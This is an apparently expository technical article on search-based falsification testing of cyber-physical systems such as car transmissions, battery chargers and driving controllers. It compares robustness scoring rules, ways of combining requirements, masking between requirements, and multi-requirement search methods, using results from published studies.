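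The full-throttle drive breaks 35 mph easily, yet it gets the best score in the table. It passes only because the engine exceeded 3,000 rpm, so the speed limit never applied. A thousand such passes would say nothing about whether the car obeys the limit. An engineer should therefore count the runs in which the "if" part held and report that number alongside the number of passes. (The table also compares rpm with mph, so one signal can mask the other, a problem for the next section.)

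*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) explains that a drive violates a requirement of this kind only if it keeps engine speed low while still accelerating enough. Extreme inputs do not achieve that balance. One team in Khandait and colleagues' competition steered the search towards an average throttle of 45% and little braking by adding a hand-written score to the robustness value. Ramezani describes a more general remedy, which is to multiply the score of the "if" part by a constant so that the optimiser tries to make that part true first.

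### How control points limit what a search can find

The search can try only the drives that the chosen control points and the interpolation between them can produce, and some effects of this choice are easy to miss.

Seven throttle points spread evenly over 50 seconds are about 8.3 seconds apart. The last two, at roughly 42 and 50 seconds, cannot affect compliance with a speed limit that applies only for the first 20 seconds. The search still varies them, so two of its ten dimensions are irrelevant to that requirement.

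The interpolation can also prevent a requirement from ever applying. One of the competition's requirements for an engine's fuel controller limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after a sudden throttle movement. A rise counts as sudden if the throttle goes from below 8.8 to above 40 degrees within 0.05 seconds. The benchmark's throttle signal has ten constant segments of 5 seconds each, so it can jump between them. If an engineer joined the same points with straight lines, even the steepest permitted rise would take about two and a half seconds to cover that range, so the condition would never hold and every run would pass. Mandrioli and colleagues find the same limitation in STL templates for rise time and overshoot, which apply only when the input contains step-like changes or stays constant between control points. They propose describing signals by their frequencies as well as their values,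 which extends these requirements to inputs with sloping lines.

In *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) tested how much the shape of the input matters. They compared repeated pulses, sine waves and piecewise signals on 44 requirements, with one, three or five parameters per input. For each combination, they ran four search methods five times each, with up to 1,000 simulations per run.

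The clearest case was a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second simulation. Only pulses violated this requirement, while sine waves and piecewise signals failed to do so with every search method and every permitted number of parameters. With three-parameter pulses, the best search method succeeded in all five runs, after 126 simulations on average. Ramezani and colleagues had introduced pulses with a hint from an earlier study, which found a counterexample that switched back and forth between the extreme inputs. Pulses were not always better. Three-parameter pulses never violated a requirement that fails only when the car goes through a particular sequence of gears at particular times, but three-parameter piecewise signals did.

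Extra parameters can make a violation harder to find. In a benchmark with five cars in a line, one requirement is that, from any moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars begins within the next 30 seconds. All four search methods found a violation in every run when the pulses had one parameter, but two of the methods never found one when the pulses had five.

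The competition bars entrants from choosing an input format that builds in knowledge of the solution, but an engineer testing a real product has no reason to follow this rule. If the engineer knows that drivers pump the brake pedal, the inputs should include pumping. A search that finds no violation covers only the inputs its format can express, so it makes sense to divide the simulation budget among several formats and record them with the result.

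### What the worst moment leaves out

Because "always" takes the smallest value in the window, the score depends on a single moment. A car that touches 121 mph once scores the same as one that holds 121 mph for ten seconds or reaches it five times. With several limits, the worst moment for one can also hide a violation of another. In an example from *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), the engine must stay at or below 4,000 rpm and the car at or below 100 mph. In the run shown, the car breaks the speed limit after 20 seconds, but the score depends only on the worst engine reading.

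Scoring a run by its worst moment can also leave a search without direction, because many different runs can get the same score. Ramezani simulated a car with adaptive cruise control, which must always keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The lead car accelerated for 7.5 seconds and then braked or held its speed, and a grid of 20 values for each phase gave 400 runs. When the lead car accelerated hard and then braked only gently, it pulled away, because the following car had a top speed of 30 m/s. The worst moment in these runs was always the start, which was identical every time, so they all had the same score.

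Researchers have proposed several alternatives:

- Additive robustness combines all the moments. If every margin z is positive, the score is 1 / (sum of 1/z), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. If any are negative, it adds up the negative ones. A correction for the simulator's time step stops the score from changing merely because the simulator samples more often.
- Averaged robustness takes a mean over time. In a simple version, the score is the mean margin if the run passes. If the run fails, passing moments count as 0, so that they cannot cancel out the violations.
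- Smoothed robustness replaces the minimum with a formula that changes gradually. Kötz and Åkesson (2026), in *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification*, use −(1/s) · ln(sum of e^(−s·z)), with s = 2. Larger values of s bring it closer to the true minimum.

Take four short runs, each with one reading per second for four seconds. The numbers in the second column are the margins below a speed limit:

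| Run | Margins | Worst moment | Additive | Averaged | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief near miss | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 0.77 | 7.75 | 1.00 |
| Long near miss | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Brief violation | −1, 10, 10, 10 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Long violation | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1.69 |

The worst-moment score does not distinguish the brief cases from the long ones, but the other three scores do. A plain average would be dangerous because it would score the brief violation at +7.25.

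Unlike the other two, smoothing is meant to give the score a slope everywhere, so that an optimiser can follow it downhill. The true minimum depends on one reading at a time, and its slope can change abruptly when another moment becomes the worst. The optimiser also needs a model of the system with usable slopes, which Kötz and Åkesson train a neural network to provide.

Smoothing the minimum makes the sign of the score unreliable. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) shows that the smoothed minimum always lies below the true one. A run with four margins of 0.5 passes, but its smoothed score with s = 2 is −0.19. The gap can grow with the number of readings. Sampling every 0.01 seconds for twenty seconds gives 2,001 readings, and if the margin is the same throughout, the smoothed score with the same s is 3.8 too low. This error is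 safe for someone designing a controller, because a positive score still guarantees a pass. It is a problem for a tester, who needs a negative score to guarantee a violation, because a run that passes can also score below zero.

*STLCG++* (2025) describes another common formula, a weighted average that gives the lowest margins the most weight. It errs in the opposite direction. For margins of −0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and the same sharpness setting of 2, the result is +0.18, so a search that relied on the sign would miss a real violation. The simple precaution is to use a smoothed score to choose the next run and the exact rules to judge it. Kötz and Åkesson also rerun every candidate violation on the original system, because their neural network only approximates that system.

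None of the alternatives is best everywhere. In Ramezani's cruise-control example, a score based on the mean varied across the region where the worst-moment score was flat, but in another region it pointed away from the violations. The additive score varied in both regions, but only very slightly. Ramezani and colleagues report that, in earlier benchmark studies, the choice of score mattered less than the choice of optimisation method. The standard score is therefore a reasonable place to start, with an alternative to try if the early results are flat.

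If duration matters for safety, the requirement should include it, not only the score. No robustness formula will make several hours at 50 °C violate a limit of 51 °C. An engineer concerned about prolonged heat could add a requirement that the battery never spend more than 30 minutes at a stretch above 45 °C. In STL, this becomes "always, eventually within 30 minutes, temperature ≤ 45 °C".

### Signals with only a few values

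The transmission has four gears, and several of its requirements concern them. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) includes a requirement that the car never enter fourth gear. A natural score is 4 minus the highest gear used, which can only be 3, 2, 1 or 0. A drive that has just entered third gear scores the same as one that is about to shift from third to fourth. The score is therefore constant across a few large regions of the parameter space and jumps between them.

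Plateaus matter less when the failure region is large. Under four of the competition's requirements, the car must stay in a given gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it. Uniform random sampling violated the second-gear version after about four simulations on average, so the plateaus hardly mattered there, but it violated the first-gear version in only one of ten trials.

An engineer who knows how the transmission chooses gears could score a continuous quantity instead, such as how far the car's speed was from the point where the transmission would change up. For the first-gear and fourth-gear versions, the team that steered its search towards 45% throttle gave the robustness value no weight and relied on hand-written targets for the shape of the throttle and brake signals. But a hand-written score can also steer a search away from failures. This search violated the first-gear version in five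 of ten trials but never violated the fourth-gear version, which random sampling violated in three.

When a requirement mixes discrete and continuous signals, only the discrete part has the same difficulty. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* includes the requirement that whenever a car is in third gear, its speed is at least 19 mph. While the car is in third gear, the search can work towards a violation by reducing the margin above 19 mph. Until then, it has only the gear signal to guide it, which changes in a few coarse steps at most.

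### Requirements tables

Engineers who prefer Simulink to temporal logic can state many requirements there instead. Engineers at Volvo Cars have drawn theirs as diagrams, and Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications*, published anonymised versions adapted to the transmission model. Simulink has also offered requirements tables since 2022. Each row states a precondition, how long it must hold, and the postcondition that must then be true. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, use the steam condenser as an example:

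| Precondition | Duration | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pressure ≤ 90.5 |
| Time between 30 and 35 s | None | Pressure above 87 and below 87.5 |
| Steam flow ≥ 4 | 5 s | Temperature > 79.3 |

Their software turns the table into a score that Simulink computes during the run, using the usual rules. In the second row, a pressure of 87.32 is 0.32 above the lower limit and 0.18 below the upper one, so the row's score is the smaller margin, 0.18. The overall score is the lowest score for any row at any time.

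While a precondition is false, however, the generated score for that row is infinite. Formica and colleagues' mathematical definition would instead give a finite value that depends on how far the precondition is from being true. Both scores have the correct sign, but the infinite one cannot guide a search towards runs in which the row applies. The third row, for example, gives no guidance until the steam flow has stayed at 4 or above for five seconds. An engineer can reduce the problem by choosing inputs that are likely to meet the preconditions.

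Formica and colleagues tested 60 combinations of a model and a table, using altered versions of three models and different limits in the tables. They ran the search ten times on each combination and found at least one failure for 51 of them, or 85%:

| Model | Combinations | With a failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 24 | 23 |
| Cruise controller | 24 | 21 |
| Simulink tutorial example | 12 | 7 |

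The 85% understates how well the search did on combinations that could fail. In five of the nine remaining cases, all from the tutorial example, the model always meets the requirements. In three others, the altered limits had probably made a violation impossible. The search clearly missed a failure only in the last case, a transmission with reduced torque. It kept searching for violations of the engine-speed limit, which this weaker version could not exceed, and missed a violation of another row.

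Individual runs were less dependable, especially on the cruise controller, where each run had only 20 simulations and 126 of 240 runs found a failure. Three of the successful cruise-controller combinations used versions in which an earlier tool had found no violations. Formica and colleagues repeated a failing test from each on an industrial driving simulator with hardware in the loop. In all three tests, the controller again violated the requirement to settle near the desired speed within 30 seconds of a change.

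Tables cannot express everything that STL can. Formica and colleagues left out the rule that a gear must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, because it places one time window inside another and they would have had to modify the model to fit it into a table. For limits with a simple condition and a duration, a table is easier to read and check than a formula. Requirements about sequences of events may still need STL.

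## Combining requirements into a single score

Most search methods need a single score for each run, even when there are several requirements. A requirements table gives each run the score of its worst row. An engineer could also add the scores together or give some more weight than others. The rule for combining scores determines which runs score highest, and therefore where the search goes next and which failures it is likely to find.

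The charger has two components to merge, one for charging time *t* and one for peak temperature *T*. With the consistent fatal value of 65 °C, they are *t / 9* and *(T + 5) / 70*, each capped at 1, and each reaches 0.8 exactly at its limit. Two made-up runs show how much the rule matters:

| | Charging time | Peak temperature | Time component | Temperature component | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
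| Run A | 8.55 h | 23 °C | 0.95 | 0.40 | Yes, misses the deadline |
| Run B | 7.02 h | 49.6 °C | 0.78 | 0.78 | No |

### The maximum

The simplest rule takes the larger component:

*κ = max{κ_time, κ_temp}*

Run A scores 0.95 and run B scores 0.78, so a criticality threshold of 0.8 flags only run A. The rule works for any number of requirements, as long as each component reaches the threshold at its own limit. Signal Temporal Logic uses the same rule with the signs reversed, so two requirements joined by "and" get the smaller of their robustness values.

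Grujic and colleagues call the choice of how to combine requirements a crucial modelling decision. They use the maximum because they want the score to reflect whichever property is more critical in each run, and to reach 0.8 if and only if the run violates at least one requirement. A weighted sum would need weights, and their case study did not rank the two requirements. The sum could also be fairly low for a run with one very bad result and one harmless one, which is a drawback when the aim is to find either kind of violation.

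For the charger, the maximum rises quickly from mild conditions once the available current drops below about 17 A, because charging slows down. It also rises as a higher current heats the battery. Where the two components are equal, the slope of the score changes abruptly, but its value does not jump. If neither component changes faster than a certain rate, the maximum doesn't either, so methods that need the score to change gradually can still use it.

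Taking the maximum gives a high score to a run that breaks one limit badly, even if its other measurements are well within their limits. A run with components of 0.78 and 0.78 scores the same as one with 0.78 and 0.40, so the maximum doesn't guide a search towards conditions that strain both requirements at once.

### The weighted sum

A weighted sum lets every component contribute:

*κ = w_time · κ_time + w_temp · κ_temp*

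The weights are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, run A scores (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675 and run B scores 0.78. Run A breaks a limit but now ranks below run B, which meets both, so no cut-off can flag run A without also flagging run B. An engineer could still judge each run from its raw measurements, but the search would concentrate on conditions like those of run B.

Changing the weights only shifts the problem to other runs. With a weight of 0.7 on time, run A scores 0.785, slightly more than run B, which still scores 0.78. But a run that finished in 3.6 hours and peaked at 61.5 °C would then score 0.565, although it breaks the temperature limit by more than ten degrees. A single violation also counts for less when there are more requirements. If one of ten equally weighted components is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is only 0.1.

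The sum also lets an improvement on one requirement offset a worsening on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a change that shortens charging by 0.9 hours and heats the battery by 7 °C leaves the score the same. Raising the charger's current often has both effects, which then partly cancel out in the score.

A sum is reasonable when the combined stress is itself the hazard. For example, if a long charge at high temperature ages the cells more than a longer charge in the cool, run B may deserve more attention than run A, and the maximum would not reflect that. The weights in the sum should be based on what is known about ageing rather than set equal by default. If the engineer knows enough to set them, it would be clearer to add a third requirement that limits the combined effect directly, with its own threshold, and include it in the maximum with the other two.

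The two made-up runs probably exaggerate the difference for this charger. Its violations occur in hot, high-current conditions, where an interrupted charge is likely to be both late and warm. A charge that was unfinished at nine hours and peaked at 45 °C would score 0.86 even with equal weights. The sum would do worse on charges that overheated but still finished quickly.

### The smooth maximum

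A smooth maximum replaces the crease with a gradual bend:

*κ = (1/s) · ln(e^(s·κ_time) + e^(s·κ_temp))*

This is the smoothed minimum from temporal logic turned upside down, and *s* again sets how closely it follows the exact rule. For the two runs, it gives:

| Sharpness *s* | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Exact maximum | 0.95 | 0.78 |

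At *s* = 2, the rule behaves much like a sum and ranks run B first. At *s* = 10, it ranks the runs correctly, but run B scores above 0.8 although it breaks no limit. The smooth maximum always exceeds the true maximum, by up to *ln(n)/s* for *n* requirements, and the gap is largest when all the components are equal. *s* must be at least 35 to keep run B's score below 0.8.

Subtracting *ln(n)/s* removes the false alarm but can hide real violations. At *s* = 10, run B then scores exactly 0.78, but a run with components of 0.81 and 0.40 scores 0.74 even though it breaks a limit. As with smoothed robustness, it is safer to guide the search with the smooth score and judge each run by the exact one.

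Near run B, a small change in either component has the same effect on the smooth score. Near run A at *s* = 10, the temperature component has less than half a percent of the total influence. The rule therefore favours severe single violations, as the maximum does, but gives some credit when several requirements are about equally close to violation. It is most useful for gradient-based optimisers. The algorithms in the charger study use only the scores themselves, so they would benefit little from it.

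### Masking

Masking occurs when one requirement dominates the combined score and hides changes in another. The most obvious cause is a difference in units, which Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019). In their example, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine speed is above 4,000 rpm. To break this rule, the search must find a moment with high rpm and low speed. The robustness value at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, so engine margins in the thousands hide changes in speed margins in the tens.

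The table below compares this raw score with a normalised one, which divides each margin by the rough range of its signal: 5,000 for engine speed and 100 for vehicle speed. The four moments in the table are made up.

| Engine speed | Vehicle speed | Raw margins | Raw score | Normalised margins | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1,000 and 40 | 1,000 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
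| 3,000 | 30 | 1,000 and 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3,900 | 60 | 100 and 40 | 100 | 0.02 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3,900 | 30 | 100 and 10 | 100 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.10 |

Slowing the car from 60 to 30 brings it closer to a violation. This lowers the normalised score at both engine speeds but leaves the raw score unchanged. The normalised score still doesn't reflect some progress, because at a speed of 60 it stays at 0.40 when the engine goes from 3,000 to 3,900 rpm. Any rule that picks one margin leaves out the other, and normalising only makes the choice less arbitrary.

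Without normalisation, the score depends on the choice of unit. Zhang and colleagues point out that if engine speed were measured in revolutions per hour, its limit would become 240,000 and the imbalance would be worse. They add that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem. When two limits are joined by "and", the score is the smaller margin, so masking usually works the other way round. A car 750 rpm below its engine limit and 20 mph below its speed limit scores 20, and the engine has no effect on the score until it is within 20 rpm of its limit.

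The charger's components are already normalised, but one requirement can still mask the others if it is much easier to violate. If the deadline were 3 hours instead of 7.2, the fatal charging time would be 3.75 hours, and every four-hour charge would score 1. The search could not then distinguish a battery that peaked at 45 °C from one that peaked at 55 °C, although only the hotter one breaks the temperature limit.

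One requirement can be much easier to break than another on the same system. Khandait and colleagues report that in the annual tool competition, uniform random sampling with a free choice of input format broke the transmission's 4,750 rpm limit after 7.6 simulations on average, but never broke the 120 mph limit. A search that combined the two requirements and stopped at the first violation would almost always report a violation of the rpm limit and leave the mph limit largely untested.

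A requirement that comes close to violation but can't be violated may hinder the search more, because the search keeps trying to violate it and never moves on to the others. The requirements-table search missed a failure in the reduced-torque transmission for this reason.

Masking is easy to detect if the monitor stores each requirement's score separately, because the engineer can then count how often each one determined the combined score. If one requirement did so in nearly every run, the search has hardly tested the others, and a method that keeps the requirements separate is better.

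### Adding a score written by an engineer

Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, use a weighted sum to merge two scores for the same requirement. Their tool, ATheNA, takes a robustness value from the temporal-logic formula and averages it with a score that an engineer has written by hand:

*f = p · f_automatic + (1 − p) · f_manual*

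Lower values are worse, and *p* is the weight on the automatic score. For the transmission's 120 mph limit, a manual score could be the average brake input minus the average throttle input, each scaled from 0 to 1. This score is lowest when the driver accelerates hard without braking. The manual score only guides the search, and ATheNA reports a violation only when the automatic score is negative. A poor manual score can therefore waste simulations but can't produce a false counterexample.

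Formica and colleagues tested seven values of *p* on 39 combinations of a requirement and a set of input ranges. For each, they ran the search 50 times with up to 300 simulations per run. Equal weights found a failure in 1,275 of the 1,950 runs, compared with 1,121 for the automatic score alone and 1,118 for the manual score alone. That is a gain of about eight percentage points over either. It varied widely between requirements:

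| Requirement | Manual only | Equal weights | Automatic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| Speed below 35 mph for 4 s if revs stay below 3,000 | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| The same, with limited throttle and heavy braking | 36% | 86% | 58% |
| Gap between the last two of five cars | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for combining scores, since neither score found that failure alone, though 6% is only three runs out of 50. On 10 of the 39 combinations, equal weights did worse than at least one single score. Choosing the best weight for each combination raised the total to 1,354 runs, but this figure is optimistic because Formica and colleagues chose the weights using the same runs they then counted. The options also included each score on its own, so the chosen weight could not do worse than either.

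In the 2026 competition, the weight on ATheNA's automatic score ranged from 0 to 0.8, depending on the team's confidence in each score, and was 0.5 for 13 of the 29 requirements. Khandait and colleagues reported mixed results. With a free choice of input format, ATheNA found a violation of a requirement on the gap between the last two cars in two of ten trials, while uniform random sampling found none. But ATheNA needed an average of 179 simulations to break the 4,750 rpm limit, compared with 7.6 for random sampling.

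Formica and colleagues wrote the manual scores after reverse-engineering the models. The other tools ran without this information, so the comparison partly measures the value of studying the system beforehand. The team lists this among the threats to the study's validity. They spent about five hours inspecting each model and tried around ten inputs on it, then took about five minutes to write the score for each requirement. They say they did not know what caused the failures, and argue that engineers would know more about their own product than the team knew about these models.

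That reply is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the method, but it doesn't make the comparison with other tools fair. A small trial gives some evidence that deep knowledge isn't essential. Two mechatronics students, working from short descriptions, wrote scores for six requirements in about six minutes each. Each student's scores led to a failure on four of the six, with one search per score. One of the six was a fuel-control requirement that the search had violated in every run at every weight, so success there is weak evidence that the students' scores were good.

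A manual score can also steer the search away from failures, as it did with the fourth-gear requirement. Formica and colleagues suggest starting with the automatic score, which takes no extra effort, then trying a manual score if that finds nothing, and finally combining the two scores.

### Templates for driving tests

Tests of automated driving have to combine a safety requirement with conditions that make the test meaningful. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a motorway test with three other cars. The tested car should move into the middle lane behind one of them while another moves into the same lane behind it. Ten parameters set the other cars' starting positions, starting times and speeds, and the timing of one lane change. In many configurations, the tested car never changes lane, or the two lane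 changes happen seconds apart. A search for small safety margins alone could use up its test runs on situations unrelated to the intended test.

Their remedy is a set of formula templates, all of which the search minimises:

- Safety margin: the smallest value of *d(t) − safeDist(t)* during the run, where *d* is the actual distance to another car and *safeDist* the distance required at that moment.
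- Position: 0 if the tested car is in the right place at a given moment, and otherwise its distance from that place.
- Timing: a similar penalty if a manoeuvre starts outside the intended time window.

The safety template subtracts a required distance from the actual gap because the smallest gap isn't always the most dangerous. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) calculates such a distance from both cars' speeds, their braking and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. With the paper's values, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of 36.6 m, but at 10 m/s they need only 5.6 m. A 30 m gap at the higher speed is therefore a violation, while a 10 m gap at the lower speed leaves 4.4 m to spare. A search that minimised the gap alone would still rank the 10 m case as more dangerous.

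The position and timing penalties must make any incorrectly arranged test score worse than every correctly arranged one. Otherwise, a car 3 m out of position could score 3 and beat a correctly placed car with a 50 m safety margin. One way to ensure this is to add a large constant, such as 1,000, whenever the arrangement is wrong. The search then creates the intended situation first and reduces the safety margin afterwards. The penalty must also shrink as the arrangement improves. Hauer and colleagues note that with a constant penalty, the search would be no better than random selection. The large constant creates a jump in the score, which suits methods that only compare scores better than methods that assume gradual change.

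When the tested car should be in a gap between two others, the penalty is its distance from the middle of the gap. A car 5 m outside a 100 m gap scores 55, while one 20 m outside a 20 m gap scores only 30, although it is further from where it should be. Using the distance to the nearest edge of the gap would avoid this. The printed formula for a car that should be behind another appears to have its sign reversed. If positions increase in the direction of travel, the formula penalises the tested car for being behind, but the text describes a penalty for being ahead.

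Hauer and colleagues prefer separate tests for each type of situation to one search over all traffic, because the results are easier to interpret and a space containing every situation may be too large to search. They also expect certification authorities to require separate tests. *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner, 2021) extends the approach to intersections.

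### Matching the rule to the aim

| Testing aim | Merging rule | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a violation of any one requirement | Maximum of normalised components | Count how often each component sets the score |
| Find conditions that strain several requirements together | Weighted sum | Justify the exchange rate and check every limit separately |
| Use an optimiser that follows slopes | Smooth maximum | Judge violations by the exact maximum |
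| Follow up an engineer's suspicion | Weighted average of automatic and manual scores | Also run searches with the automatic score alone |
| Test one type of traffic situation | Penalty until the situation is right, then the safety margin | Make every penalty worse than any safety margin |
| Find a violation of each requirement | No merging | Divide the simulation budget among the requirements |

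## Searching for several kinds of violation without merging them

An engineer who wants a violation of each requirement can run a separate search for each one. Each search has its own score, so one requirement cannot mask another and nobody has to choose weights. But the searches divide the simulation budget, so with N runs and n requirements, each search gets N/n runs. The charger's 4,000 runs would leave 2,000 for the deadline and 2,000 for the temperature limit, which is plenty. For a transmission with 35 requirements and 3,000 runs, each search would get only 85. If 1% of configurations violate a requirement, 85 random runs have a 57% chance of finding a violation, whereas 3,000 are almost certain to find one.

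Much of this computation is avoidable. Camilli and Mirandola (2024), in *Multi-requirement Parametric Falsification*, point out that simulation takes a lot of computation, but checking a requirement against a finished run takes little. The engineer should therefore check every run against every requirement, whichever search produced it. A drive meant to break the speed limit may also break an engine limit. If one search succeeds early, the engineer can give its remaining runs to the others.

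Random sampling benefits most from this sharing. It chooses configurations without regard to any requirement, so 3,000 shared runs test each of the 35 requirements as well as 3,000 runs reserved for that requirement would. A guided search benefits less, because runs aimed at one requirement may lie far from violations of the others. Shared random sampling is therefore the baseline that a method for several requirements has to beat. Separate guided searches still make sense when there are only a few requirements, or when each needs its own input format or hand-written score.

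### Focusing on one requirement at a time

Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, combine shared runs with guided search. Their method concentrates on one requirement at a time but scores every run against all the requirements not yet violated. The requirements share one simulation budget, so if the search concentrates on one that is impossible to violate, it may run out of simulations before it reaches one that it could have violated.

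The method has three stages:

1. It tries extreme values of the inputs, which often violate the easy requirements, and stops early if these runs produce nothing new.
2. It changes one parameter at a time to estimate which parameters affect each remaining requirement's score. With ten parameters, one pass takes 11 runs, and the method made 90 passes.
3. It picks the remaining requirement with the lowest robustness value so far. An optimiser varies only the parameters that affect this requirement, while the others take random values and may violate something else by luck. When the search succeeds or uses up its share of runs, the method moves on to another requirement.

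Picking the lowest value makes sense only if the values for all requirements are on the same scale. The method divides each margin by the largest absolute margin for the same limit in that run, so all values lie between −1 and 1. This can be done without knowledge of the system, but it can lose information. For example, a signal that stays constant just below its limit gets the same value, 1, as one that stays constant far below it.

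The test case was the public transmission model with requirements modelled on industrial ones, rather than a commercial product. Besides safety limits, the set included activation requirements, which check that a test was demanding enough. For a 120 mph limit, for example, at least one drive should exceed 100 mph. A larger version of the model added 11 artificial inputs and requirements that extreme values alone could not violate. The baseline spent 5 to 9% of its runs on extreme values and the rest on uniform random sampling. Each method had 3,000 runs and ten repetitions, with these average results:

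| Model and limits | Safety requirements | Violated by baseline | Violated by focused search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, easier limits | 16 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| Standard, harder limits | 16 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Extra inputs, easier limits | 32 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Extra inputs, harder limits | 32 | 18.3 | 19.3 |

Focused search violated at most one more requirement than the baseline. It was also slower, needing 1.3 to 1.9 times as many runs on average for the requirements it did violate, mainly because the second stage used about a third of the budget. The third stage violated the requirement it focused on in 51 of 243 attempts. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues call the baseline surprisingly efficient.

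Focusing is most likely to be worthwhile when a system has many inputs, each requirement depends on only a few of them, and random sampling has already falsified the easy requirements. The second stage also produces a chart of which inputs affect which requirements, and the team found at Volvo Cars that such a chart can help newcomers understand a large model.

### Scoring one part of a formula at a time

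ForeSee, one of the tools in the annual competition, avoids masking between the parts of a single requirement. It computes a numerical margin for only one part and treats the rest as true or false. Khandait and colleagues explain that it therefore never has to compare margins from different parts, which may be in different units, such as rpm and mph.

The car in the previous section that was 750 rpm below its engine limit and 20 mph below its speed limit scored only 20. If ForeSee scores the engine part, the same car scores 750, and a drive that comes within 300 rpm of the limit scores 300. If the car breaks the speed limit, the whole requirement fails immediately, so the tool always detects that violation.

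Scoring some parts of a rule leaves the search without guidance. Suppose ForeSee scores the speed part of the earlier rule that speed must be above 20 whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. Every drive that never exceeds 4,000 rpm gets the same passing score, however close the engine came to 4,000 rpm.

ForeSee therefore has to learn which part of the formula to score. It arranges the formula as a tree, with "and" and "or" as branching points and single limits at the ends. It follows a path to one limit, runs a short optimisation with that limit's margin as the score, and records how much the score improved. Later paths favour branches that led to large improvements, with some preference for those rarely tried. This is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. The trial runs take computing time, which is wasted if every part is equally hard to violate.

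ForeSee's competition results are mixed. One requirement for the five cars in a line is that all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. With a free choice of input format, ForeSee violated it in all ten trials, after 102 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in seven trials and needed 338. But on a pacemaker requirement that sets an upper and a lower limit on the number of paced beats, random sampling succeeded in eight trials and ForeSee in none. ForeSee is worth trying alongside other searches when a formula combines signals with very different ranges.

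### Separate models that learn from the same runs

Bayesian optimisation builds a surrogate model of the score from earlier runs and uses it to choose the next run. If the score is the minimum of several robustness values, the model has to fit a surface with creases where the lowest value switches from one requirement to another. In *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (2021), Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos instead fit a separate model to each requirement. Each model predicts its requirement's score at untried configurations and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method uses both to calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new run is predicted to lower the lowest score yet seen for any requirement. It simulates the configuration with the largest expected improvement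 in any model, then updates all the models from that run.

They illustrate the difference with three made-up scores that depend on one parameter between 0 and 1. The lowest point is at 0.72. After the same four runs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would try 0.4 next, while the method with separate models would try 0.67.

One test system was a simulated F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The requirements were that the aircraft not crash, that the autopilot eventually switch off, and that roll and pitch be steady when it does. The scores for these requirements had very different scales. The separate models found a violation in all 50 repetitions, after 16 runs on average. The single model found one in 38 repetitions, after 24 runs on average. On the transmission, where the scores for the three requirements had similar scales, the methods performed about equally, with 48 and 49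 successes. Separate models take more computation, in proportion to the number of requirements, but this matters little if each simulation takes minutes.

Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation, from the same research group, extends the idea to larger sets of requirements. In Khandait and colleagues' 2026 version, the search starts with 100 sampled configurations and uses what the requirements have in common to guide later runs. It concentrates on a promising subset of requirements and drops each requirement once it finds a violation. It has 1,500 runs for all the requirements on a model, whereas other tools get 1,500 runs for each requirement.

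This looks like a tenfold saving on the transmission, which has ten requirements. With the fixed input format, conjunctive Bayesian optimisation found violations in 90 of 100 cases (ten requirements with ten trials each), and random sampling also found 90. But random runs can be shared too. If a random search had used the same 1,500 runs to test all ten requirements, it should also have found about 90. The two methods differed in which requirements they violated:

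| Transmission requirement | Random sampling | Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 mph for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Speed below 50 mph for 8 s if revs stay below 3,000 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Speed below 65 mph for 20 s if revs stay below 3,000 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The other seven | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

The guided search found the one violation that random sampling always missed, but was less reliable on two others. A tester could start with shared random runs and then use the models to guide the remaining runs.

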